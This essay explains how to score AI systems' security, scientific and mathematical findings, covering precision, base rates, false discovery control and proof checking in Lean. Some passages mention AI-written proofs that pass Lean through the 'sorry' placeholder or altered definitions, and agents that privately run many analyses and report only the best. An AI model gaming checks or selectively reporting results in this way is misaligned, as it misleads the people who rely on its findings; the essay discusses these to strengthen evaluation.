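# Separating Lucky Hits from Competence in AI-Discovered Findings

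## What it means to score an AI system's findings

AI systems now search software for security flaws, propose scientific hypotheses and write mathematical proofs in bulk, and some of what they produce is true. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models in software security, found that AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop) had discovered, confirmed and patched flaws in real programs without human intervention even before the restricted frontier models of 2026. Scoring such a system means deciding how much credit it earns for its true findings when it also produced false ones, or when nobody recorded how often it failed.

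Suppose two systems search the same program for security bugs and each reports ten real ones, but one files 12 reports in total and the other files 2,000.

Suppose also that both systems found the same ten bugs. Once somebody has sorted the true reports from the false, the two lists are equally useful to the people who maintain the program, because a patch protects users just as well whichever system found the bug. The lists differ only in how long they take to sort. At an hour per report, one takes 12 hours and the other takes 2,000, roughly a year of an engineer's working time.

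Now suppose the maintainers want to decide which system to run on their next program, or whether to believe a report that nobody has checked yet. They need to know how competent each system is, and they can't judge that from the value of the ten bugs. Competence here means a stable tendency to produce true findings on a stated class of problems at a higher rate than guessing would. Guessing would almost never produce the 12-report system's record. The 2,000-report system may be unable to tell flawed code from sound code at all, in which case its ten bugs are lucky hits, meaning true findings that its method would be unlikely to repeat or that guessing at the same volume would also have produced.

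A finding can also show competence but have only modest worth. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old flaw that Anthropic's model found in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. Every human reviewer and every fuzzer (a program that feeds software random input and waits for a crash) had missed it, which suggests skill. Yet the researchers judged the flaw hard to turn into a working attack, so its practical worth was modest. People disagree over whether credit should depend on the result or the method behind it, but that disagreement only makes sense once the two are distinguished.

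### Four cells and the rates that come from them

A *candidate* is anything a system puts forward as a finding before anyone has checked it: a bug report, a hypothesis, a proof. A *hit* is a candidate that checking shows to be true. To get from these to rates, one also needs the cases about which the system kept silent. Let the program in the example have 10,000 functions, of which 50 contain a flaw, and let each report concern a different function. The record of the 2,000-report system then looks like this:

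| | Flawed functions | Sound functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 10 | 1,990 | 2,000 |
| Not reported | 40 | 7,960 | 8,000 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of cases in the pool that are true (50 in 10,000, or 0.5%). *Precision* is the share of the system's candidates that are true (10 in 2,000, again 0.5%). *Recall* is the share of true cases that the system finds (10 of 50, or 20%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of false cases that the system reports as true (1,990 of 9,950, also 20%).

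Those matching pairs show that the system does no better than chance. Its precision equals the base rate, so we would expect 2,000 functions picked at random to include ten hits too, and it flags sound and flawed functions at the same rate. The 12-report system has 10 true positives, 2 false positives, 40 false negatives and 9,948 true negatives. Its recall is the same 20%, but its precision is 83% and its false-positive rate is about 0.02%.

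Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system classifies correctly, is a poor guide when true cases are rare, because nearly all of it comes from not reporting sound code. A system that never reports anything would score 99.5% on this program, and the 12-report system scores 99.58%.

Precision and recall matter to different people. A survey of AI agents in security, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), ties precision to whether a security team can trust the reports it receives, and recall to whether important flaws are missed. Measuring precision requires someone to check the reports, while measuring recall requires a complete list of the true cases, which doesn't exist for a live program. This is why Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran two separate studies of automated bug detectors. They tested how many of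 265 known flaws the tools could find, and counted false warnings on 24 actively maintained projects.

A test can also lack examples without the flaw being tested for. The test set in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) contained only vulnerable functions, so false positives were impossible and precision was 1.0 by construction, as the paper acknowledges. A program that always printed "vulnerable" would have had perfect precision and recall on this set. Recall on such a test may show what a model misses, but it cannot show whether the model can tell vulnerable functions from safe ones.

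### Problems, attempts and candidates

The *denominator* is everything a system tried, which we compare with the number of hits. It can count at least three things. Suppose a system works on 100 unsolved mathematical problems and makes 50 attempts at each. An internal filter discards nearly all of the 5,000 attempts, and the system submits eight proofs, each of a different problem, of which six are correct.

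The system was right on 75% of its eight candidate proofs, solved 6% of the problems, and succeeded in 0.12% of its attempts, or about one in 830. All three figures are correct, but they are useful to different people. The 75% matters to someone deciding whether to read one of the proofs. The 6% matters to someone who hopes to see a particular problem solved, and who might also ask how that figure grows with more attempts, which the pass@k measure tracks. The 0.12% matters to whoever is paying for the computing.

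The choice can change a reported cost as well as a percentage. The most serious bug that Anthropic's model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but the whole search took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". No one could have known in advance which run would find the bug. Still, charging the full $20,000 to this one bug would overstate its cost, since the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings.

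A low success rate does not prove incompetence if other models do worse on the same set of attempts. In another of Anthropic's tests, models got one run at each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Mythos Preview took complete control of the program in ten runs, or about one in 700. Two earlier Claude models never did so from the same entry points.

An AI system's successes are hard to score when the denominator is missing or someone picks it afterwards. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without the number of times the model had wrongly flagged code. Anthropic had published one reassuring figure, that human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure measures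 agreement on how bad the reviewed bugs were, not how often the model raised false alarms before any filtering. Schneier and Lie were right to want the number of false alarms before treating the showcased bugs as typical.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of AI systems that run physical experiments, recommends fixing the unit of success before collecting any data, such as an attempted experiment, a valid observation or an independently confirmed claim. A researcher who switches units later can pass off a completed run as a valid result, or the best reading of a long campaign as a discovery. The review counts every trial that met its starting criterion as an attempt, including interrupted and failed ones. Outsiders can seldom reconstruct such a count. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and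 found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

### Who or what decides that a candidate is true

Every rate so far requires a *checker*, which is whatever decides if a candidate is true, such as a program, an experiment, another model or a human expert. Checkers also make mistakes. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical model of machine discovery, gives the checker separate probabilities of accepting a valid candidate and of accepting an invalid one. There is no reason to expect a checker that does well on one to do well on the other.

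Ding and colleagues rank checkers by how far a pass guarantees the truth and how hard it is to pass without being right. Proof assistants come first, then tests that run code, then physical experiments and simulators. Human judgment ranks well below these, and a model's assessment of its own work ranks last. Software security, laboratory science and mathematics each rely on a different kind of checker in this ranking.

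The usual way to check a bug report is to run an input that makes the program crash or gives an attacker control. For memory errors, a tool named AddressSanitizer monitors the running program and halts it at the first forbidden read or write. Once the triggering input exists, the check takes almost no effort. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real. The tool partly explains that perfect precision, because a system that can test possible bugs privately discards the false ones before anyone counts them as candidates.

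When a finding comes without a demonstration, people have to check it themselves. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes scans the internet company ran on more than fifty of its own code repositories, criticizes findings hedged with "possibly" and "could in theory" because each takes human attention to dismiss. A crash test also misses some flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person without crashing. And a real flaw may be somewhere no attacker can reach, so Cloudflare added a separate stage to trace whether outside input reaches the faulty code.

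**Hypotheses.** Scientific hypotheses must be tested by experiment, and experiments are expensive. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) gives the example of a drug company that can afford to test perhaps 500 of 40,000 candidate molecules, where each false positive uses up a laboratory slot costing thousands of dollars. The result may still be ambiguous. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesizes inorganic materials, reported 40 successes, but four of them remained inconclusive after a reanalysis because the measurements were not enough to determine which material the robot had made. A negative result can also mislead if the sample was so badly prepared that the experiment did not test the hypothesis. Repeating an experiment does not always help. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* points out that when two explanations predict the same readings under every available measurement,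 more runs cannot show which is correct.

Traditionally, an expert checks a theorem by reading its proof. Expert time is scarce, and AI systems now use it up fast. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) ran groups of agents on theoretical problems for a few weeks and estimated that a full review of the output would take them months. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) therefore requires an automatic filter to reject as many invalid solutions as possible before an expert sees them, while discarding few valid ones. Expert readers also miss errors. In controlled trials of peer review that Gusev and Bernal Neira collect, reviewers caught only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. Few comparable measurements exist for mathematical proofs, so the figure is more a warning about expert reading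 in general than an estimate for mathematics.

### Lean

The alternative to the expert reader is a proof assistant. AI developers mostly use Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics. The author first writes the theorem as a line of code in which every object has an exact type, such as natural number or real number, and then writes the proof as code too. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, earlier theorems and a short list of axioms. Because the kernel is small, people can audit it, and they don't have to trust the author's reasoning, which matters a good deal when the author is a language model.

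Running the check takes little effort. Most of the work is translating ordinary mathematics into Lean's language, and AI has greatly reduced it. People took more than a decade, until 2014, to formalize the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, in proof assistants. In September 2026, OpenAI's system took 17 hours to formalize and check its result that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth outside force. The written report of that result is 166 pages long.

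The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *Lean Atlas* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that is asked to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" but does not specify the type of number. Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers, where division drops the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable and passes the check. Subtraction can cause a similar error, since Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 in the natural numbers. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them.

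Such errors are common enough to distort scores. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic detectors over about 10,000 problems from five widely used collections of Lean problems and their variants. They found 398 defects that a machine could certify, including false theorems and theorems with impossible assumptions. Some defects were copied from one variant to another, so the count should not be read as an error rate. But a system that proves a theorem with impossible assumptions has not produced a hit, even if the Lean kernel accepts the proof.

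A file can also pass Lean without proving the theorem. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that tells Lean to assume a result, and one audit that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite rejected 19 of 44 AI-written proofs because they compiled but relied on it. A simple command that lists every axiom behind a theorem reveals any use of `sorry`, but not a definition that someone has altered to make the theorem easy. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends a stricter tool, comparator, for both. A trusted person writes the theorem and its definitions in advance, and comparator accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly that statement from permitted axioms. Someone must still check that the statement is the right one, but this usually means reading far less than the proof.

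## How many successes chance would produce

Checking a candidate takes time, so whoever receives one wants to know beforehand how likely it is to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives the answer from the base rate b, the recall r and the false-positive rate f. In a pool of N cases the system reports b × r × N true ones and (1 − b) × f × N false ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

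precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would report 18 of the vulnerable functions and 499 of the 9,980 sound ones. Its precision would be 18 in 517, or 3.5%. Perfect recall would raise that only to 3.9%. For half of the reports to be true at 90% recall, the detector could make only 18 false reports, a false-positive rate of about 0.18%.

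The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds that a report is true equal the odds in the pool multiplied by r/f. Here the pool odds are 1 to 499 and r/f is 18, so the odds that a report is true are 18 to 499. Only r/f depends on the detector. The same detector would have a precision of 67% on a program where one function in ten is vulnerable.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about programs that watch computer logs for break-ins. Its example is a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so only two records in 100,000 are signs of an intrusion. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. With a false alarm on one record in 1,000, about 2% would be. Recall matters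 far less, because cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. Several of the detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this installation. The article acknowledges that its traffic figures were assumptions, but any search for rare things has the same problem. An AI system that extends its search from suspicious code to all code lowers the base rate, so its precision falls even if its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

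### Ioannidis's formula and the replies to it

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same arithmetic to science. A study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that is real, is recall under another name. Its significance level α, usually 0.05, is the false-positive rate. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that researchers test, the share of positive findings that are true is

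(power × R) / (power × R + α)

A finding is therefore more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds α. Ioannidis gives the example of a scan of 100,000 gene variants, of which perhaps ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, a variant that just crosses the 0.05 threshold goes from a 1-in-10,000 chance of being real to 12 in 10,000, so the claim is still almost certainly false.

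He then added a bias term u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance by trying new subgroups until one works. With u at 10%, the variant's chance drops to 4.4 in 10,000. Using plausible values for different kinds of research, he estimated that about 85% of findings are true in good randomized trials that start at even odds, 20% in well-powered exploratory epidemiology, and roughly 0.1% in mass screening.

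The main critics accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the proof partly circular, because the only study types whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were those Ioannidis had assumed were at least 50% likely to be true beforehand. They also objected that he treated all p-values below 0.05 alike, although a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.049. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as strong as the one observed. Finally, they argued that even his "minimal" bias of 10% drastically weakened the evidence any study could provide.

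Ioannidis (2007) answered that the formula works with any threshold, and that most small or non-randomized research would probably stay below 50% even without bias. He also showed that, however powerful the studies, a finding cannot be more than 50% credible unless u is smaller than R. If one in 10,000 of an AI system's candidates is true and a faulty checking procedure passes one in 1,000 of the false ones, collecting more data for each candidate will not help until someone repairs the procedure.

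Jager and Leek (2013), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to measure the share of false discoveries directly, using 5,322 p-values from abstracts in five leading medical journals. P-values below 0.05 should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no real effect and cluster near zero when there is one, so the share of false results can be estimated from the overall distribution. They estimated that 14% of the reported discoveries were false. They acknowledge that the method is weaker if researchers run twenty tests and report only the best, because false results then cluster near zero too.

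Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, avoided some of these difficulties by estimating only the largest false share that the data allow. In the worst case, the tests detect every real effect, so that all the negative results come from false hypotheses. If a share d of all tests is positive, the false share of the positives is then at most

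((1 − d) / d) × (α / (1 − α))

With 30 positives in 100 tests at α = 0.05, at most 12% of the positives are false. Journals prefer positive results, so the two researchers had to estimate d, the share of tests that are positive, before publication. For clinical trials, they estimated a maximum of 13% false positives among the positive results, with an uncertainty range of 8% to 21%. If the tests are valid, anyone with an AI system's complete log could apply the formula without knowing any right answers, but a log of successes alone is not enough.

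Another objection was that Ioannidis's model sorts hypotheses into true and false, while real effects vary in size. Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, simulated fields with continuous effect sizes and found that Ioannidis's conclusion still holds wherever his assumptions about bias, power and base rates do. Those assumptions evidently don't hold for good clinical trials, so Ioannidis's title is too sweeping. Generating hypotheses in bulk, with or without AI, looks more like the gene scan than a clinical trial unless the hypotheses are filtered first.

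Ioannidis argued that findings are less reliable when many teams chase the same question. Goodman and Greenland replied that more teams produce more false positives but don't raise the share of positives that are false. Ioannidis answered that his formula concerned the chance that at least one team reports a positive. Both sides are right, because they are describing different quantities. In the gene scan, a positive from one team named in advance has a 12-in-10,000 chance of being true, however many other teams are working. If we know only that at least one of ten teams got a positive, the chance that the finding is true is about 2.5 in 10,000. (Ioannidis prints 1.5, which does not follow from his formula.) The same reasoning applies to ten runs of an AI system when the operator reports only that one of them succeeded.

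### Testing a record against guessing

One way to judge a system by its whole record is to calculate how often guessing would do as well. Suppose a system makes 1,000 guesses, and each has a 1% chance of being right by luck. Luck alone would yield 10 hits on average. A system with 14 hits has beaten that average by 40%, but the probability of getting 14 or more from pure guessing is between 0.13 and 0.14, so roughly one guesser in seven would do as well. Sixteen hits would just reach the customary 0.05 threshold, and only about one guesser in 300 would get 20 or more.

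The same percentage surplus is much stronger evidence of competence when the system makes more guesses. With 100,000 guesses and 1,400 hits, the system would again be 40% above the chance average, but now by nearly 13 standard deviations, so luck would no longer be a serious explanation. There would be no doubt that the system has some competence, but it would have very little, since 98.6% of its guesses would still be wrong.

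The test depends entirely on the chance rate, which the evaluator has to supply. The simplest choice is the success rate of random selection from the same pool, which Axelsson also uses as the minimum standard for detectors. The system with 2,000 bug reports in the earlier example does no better than random selection, because its recall equals its false-positive rate.

Random selection is often too easy a baseline to beat. Long functions tend to contain more bugs than short ones because they contain more code, so a script that flags the longest functions would beat random choice without analyzing what the code does. A simple script, an older tool or a weaker model is usually a fairer baseline for a system whose developers claim that it reasons about code. When answers come from a small set, evaluators can also calculate how often a program that just lists possible answers would succeed.

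A small error in the chance rate can invalidate the test. If luck succeeds 1.5% of the time instead of 1%, the average is 15 hits, and about one guesser in eight will get at least 20, which looked like a one-in-300 event at the 1% rate. The count of guesses can also be wrong. The calculation assumes that each guess succeeds or fails independently, so if 14 hits are the same faulty routine copied into 14 files, they are closer to one success than to 14.

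Machine-learning researchers often compare two models on many overlapping splits of one dataset and treat the results as independent. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, applied such a test to models that did not differ. The test had a nominal error rate of 5% but found a difference 37% of the time. In a small case study of five proposed improvements to a wine classifier, the flawed test gave three of them p-values below 0.0001. A valid test on separate data gave those three p-values of 0.125 or more. One of the three, rescaling the inputs, does help on this data, but the sample was too small for the valid test to detect it.

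### How far one success should move belief

Most announcements concern a single success, which is too little for a test against chance. A likelihood ratio can still show what the success is worth as evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the system is competent, divided by the probability of the same observation if the system is guessing. Multiplying the earlier odds of competence by this ratio gives the new odds. (The r/f of the vulnerability detector is a likelihood ratio too, for the question of whether a report is true.)

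Suppose a competent system would solve 20% of the problems in some class and a guesser would solve 1%. An observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is competent, or odds of 1 to 9. What should the observer conclude if the system solves one problem?

| What the observer knows | Likelihood ratio | New chance of competence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tried one problem, chosen in advance, and solved it | 20 | 69% |
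| It tried 50 problems and solved at least one | 2.5 | 22% |
| It tried 50 problems and solved exactly one | about 1/1,700 | below 0.01% |

The solved problem is the same in each row and equally useful to anyone who needed the answer, but as evidence of the system's competence it ranges from strong support to near refutation. In the second row, the competent system is almost sure to have at least one success in 50 attempts, but a guesser also has a 39% chance, so hearing about a success does little to distinguish the two. In the last row, the observer also knows about the 49 failures. A system with a 20% success rate would almost never fail that often, but so many failures would be unsurprising at a 2% rate. This record is therefore evidence against a 20% success rate, but not against every lower one.

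The starting odds are a matter of judgment. Colquhoun (2019), in *A response to critiques of 'The reproducibility of research'*, proposes that scientists report the risk of a false positive beside every p-value, but concedes that there are infinitely many ways to calculate that risk and that his own choice is arbitrary. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by publishing the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own starting odds.

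Repeated successes make the starting odds matter less. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended Ioannidis's formula to cases where several studies of the same question succeed. If a hypothesis has prior odds of 1 to 10 and is tested in ten studies with 80% power each, it has about a 20% chance of being true when at least one study is positive and a 90% chance when at least three are. At prior odds of 1 to 10,000, three positives in ten raise the chance to only 0.9%, and it takes six to pass 70%. These figures assume that the studies fail independently. Ten runs of one AI model on the same data will probably share many of their mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence.

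### The winner's curse

The best of many records overstates the competence of the system behind it, even when every record is accurate. Suppose 20 systems with no skill each make 1,000 guesses, and each guess has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one system reaches 14 hits is about 94%. The best record will typically have 16 hits, which would pass the 0.05 test if considered alone. If the system's developers then announce a 1.6% success rate, that rate will probably fall to about 1% on the next 1,000 problems.

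Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize most. Even a skilled system that comes first in a large field has usually had some luck, so its score reflects both skill and luck. Neves and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated literature. When studies are small, a true effect often reaches significance only if sampling error exaggerates it, so the published effects are too large on average. The standard remedy is to choose the winner on one set of problems and measure it on another. An evaluator who can't do that should at least say how many systems, prompts and runs the winner was chosen from.

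### Controlling the false share of a list

If an AI system tests 2,000 hypotheses at the 0.05 level and none is true, about 100 will pass by chance. The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false claim. For 2,000 tests the threshold becomes 0.000025, which many real effects also fail to meet.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed the milder aim of limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false claims among the claims reported (counted as zero when none are reported). They reasoned that, for many purposes, a few false leads do no harm as long as they are a small part of the list. Their example is a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. The analyst sorts the p-values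 from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank divided by the number of tests, times the tolerated false discovery rate, here 5%.

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank/15 × 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
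| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |
| 10–15 | 0.3240 to 1.0000 | 0.0333 to 0.0500 |

The analyst then moves up from the bottom of the table until a p-value is within its limit. That first happens at rank 4, so the analyst reports the results at ranks 1 to 4. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would have accepted nine results, and the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 would have accepted only three. The fourth result, lower mortality, happened to be the most important.

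Moving up from the bottom matters because a p-value can exceed its own limit and still qualify. If the fourth value had been 0.015 and the fifth 0.016, the fourth would have exceeded its limit, but with the fifth within its limit of 0.0167, both would still have qualified.

The limits come from estimating how many false results chance would produce. Reporting every result with a p-value of at most t from 15 tests should produce at most 15 × t false results by chance. At t = 0.0095 that is 0.14 false results among four reported, or 3.6%. At t = 0.0201 it is 0.30 among five, or 6%, which is over the 5% target. The procedure picks the longest list whose estimated share of false results is within the target. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that this also keeps the false discovery rate within the target if the tests are independent.

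### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't be applied until all the p-values are available. But an automated research system tests one hypothesis at a time and uses the result to choose the next, so nobody knows in advance how many tests there will be. Halving the threshold at every test would keep the sum of the thresholds from exceeding 0.05, but after a dozen tests almost nothing would pass.

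*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) develops a better method, LORD ("levels based on recent discovery"). It builds on earlier work that treats the tolerated error as a budget. The analyst starts with a small amount, uses some of it on each test, and gains more whenever a test yields a discovery. A discovery allows further tests because it lengthens the list of claims, and a longer list can contain more false claims at the same percentage.

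In the version that Sargsyan uses, α is the target rate, W is the starting budget, and γ(1), γ(2), γ(3) and so on are shrinking weights that add up to 1. The threshold for test number t is

γ(t) × W + (α − W) × (the sum of γ(t − s) over all earlier discoveries, where s is the number of the test that made each one)

The first part spends the starting budget ever more thinly. The second spends the rewards from earlier discoveries, mostly soon after each one. With α = 0.05 and W = 0.005, Sargsyan shows how the rule would treat five illustrative p-values:

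| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first discovery makes the next threshold nine times as high. The second hypothesis fails here, though it would have passed at a fixed threshold of 0.05. Later variants are less strict. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) compares several, including LORD++, whose thresholds are never lower than those of this version.

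Sargsyan's design builds LORD into an AI research system so that the language model cannot skip it. In the program that runs the experiments, code that tests a hypothesis without updating the budget fails to compile. The model writes the code for each idea, but a fixed harness supplies the data and performs the statistical test. In simulations with 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were true, a fixed threshold of 0.05 found 64% of the true effects, but 41% of its discoveries were false. LORD reduced the false share to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true effects. The fixed threshold therefore produced 128 true findings and about 90 false ones, while LORD produced 58 true findings and hardly any false ones. Which is preferable depends on how much time and money it takes to check the extra 90.

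### Assumptions behind the guarantees

LORD cannot correct invalid p-values. The flawed test in the wine study produced p-values small enough to pass LORD's strict thresholds, so the system would have reported three discoveries while applying LORD correctly. The design also does not prevent the language model from choosing a baseline so poor that any change would beat it, as Sargsyan acknowledges.

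Independence is harder to secure. Javanmard and Montanari prove their main result for the case where the p-values of false hypotheses are independent of all the others. They note that this independence is often lost by testing several hypotheses on the same data or by choosing the next hypothesis in light of earlier results. An AI research agent normally does both. To avoid this problem, Sargsyan sets aside a separate portion of the data for each hypothesis before testing begins. With 100 hypotheses, each gets a hundredth of the data, and small effects go undetected. The design worked well when data were plentiful. In a test with about 720 held-out examples per hypothesis, it found all three real improvements and rejected both sham ones.

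Even when every assumption holds, the false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the search. If a search reports a single discovery, the share of its discoveries that are false is either 0% or 100%, whatever the target rate was. Javanmard and Montanari warn that the actual share can be well above its average when discoveries are few, as they usually are in a search for rare and important results. Other methods relax other assumptions. For example, the AI system Popper uses sequential tests that remain valid when the experimenter decides along the way whether to continue.

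All these procedures also need a p-value for each candidate and an accurate count of the tests. A mathematical proof or a crashing input has no natural p-value, so the checker has to rule out false findings of those kinds. If an agent tries 40 analyses in private and submits the best one, Benjamini-Hochberg and LORD will both count it as a single test, and their guarantees will no longer hold.

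## What imperfect checking costs

An AI system needs only some computing time to write another candidate proof, but the mathematician who checks it reads no faster than before. The mathematician Terence Tao argues that AI is driving the cost of generating ideas toward zero and making verification the bottleneck, as The Decoder reported. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical subjects may speed up first, because software such as Lean can do much of their checking. In other fields people have to do the checking, as maintainers of open-source software do with their queues of bug reports.

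Expert checking is slow. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. That is nearly six hours per paper, and they were only assessing other reviewers' comments. If checking each candidate finding took that long, a system that produced 1,000 a week would need more than 140 full-time experts.

Experts may also decline to review the candidates. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, assumes that reviewers weigh the scientific contribution they expect their time to make against what else they could do with it. If that is right, a large number of mostly false candidates increases the need for reviewers while giving each of them less reason to review.

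### How many candidates an expert must read

One response is to put an automatic filter, usually another language model, between the system and the expert. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* measures such a filter by how many candidates the expert has to read for every true one.

Let p be the share of true candidates among the N that the system produces. The filter's *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of false candidates that it rejects. Its *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of true candidates that it rejects by mistake. The filter then passes p × (1 − FNR) × N true candidates and (1 − p) × (1 − TNR) × N false ones, and the expert reads them all. Dividing the total by the number of true ones gives

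readings per true candidate kept = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

The 1 is the true candidate, and the fraction is the number of false candidates the expert reads for each true one. The expression is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for precision, because 1 − TNR is the false-positive rate and 1 − FNR is recall.

Suppose that 1% of candidates are true. Without a filter, the expert reads 100 candidates for each true one. With a filter that has an FNR of 5%, the expert reads about 104 × (1 − TNR) false candidates for each true one. Counting the true one, that is about 43 candidates if the filter rejects 60% of the false ones, 11 if it rejects 90%, and two if it rejects 99%.

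This number barely reflects lost discoveries. If the filter with a TNR of 90% wrongly rejected half of the true candidates instead of 5%, the expert's load would rise only from 11 to 21 readings. The expert would probably never learn of the loss, because nobody reads what the filter rejects.

Plain accuracy doesn't help either. As with the bug reports, rejecting everything scores well when true cases are rare. Here, doing so is 99% accurate, while the filter with a TNR of 90% and an FNR of 5% is about 90% accurate.

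The one-sided objective avoids both problems. The user first sets a limit on the FNR, say 5%, by judging how much a lost discovery matters, and then looks for the filter with the highest TNR within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson introduced this approach to two kinds of error for statistical tests in 1933.

### Proposing errors and then checking them

Making a filter stricter can reject more false candidates, but it also rejects more true ones. Reducing one error without increasing the other requires better judgment. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* introduced OSVerify in October 2026, a system intended to improve judgment by splitting the work in two.

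In OSVerify, a language model acting as proposer looks for possible errors in a proof. It examines the whole text, then halves and quarters of it, always with the full proof in view. A validator, normally the same model with different instructions, judges separately whether each suspected error is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to invalidate the proof. The validator repeats each judgment 16 times, and OSVerify rejects the proof if any single error gets enough votes.

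Checking a specific proposed error should be easier than searching a long argument for an unknown one. On research-level proofs, the model scored a randomly chosen bad item worse than a good one 68% of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90% of the time when it judged proposed errors. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because people labeled the proofs while a stronger AI model labeled the errors.

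The researchers tested OSVerify on three sets of mathematical proofs. Putnam100 uses problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Hard2Verify contains AI-written solutions to difficult problems that experts marked step by step. FirstProof-Eval contains attempts at the research questions of First Proof, a challenge described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Mathematicians chose questions for it that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The baseline was voting, in which the same model judges the whole proof 16 times. The table gives the share of false proofs that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the true ones.

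| Test set | False and true proofs | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With OSVerify, an expert would have had 46% fewer false proofs to read than with voting, on average across the three sets. After the researchers trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors, the reduction was 57%. If the FirstProof-Eval rates held in a pool where 1% of proofs were true, the expert would read about 68 proofs per true one with voting, 45 with OSVerify and still 40 with the trained version.

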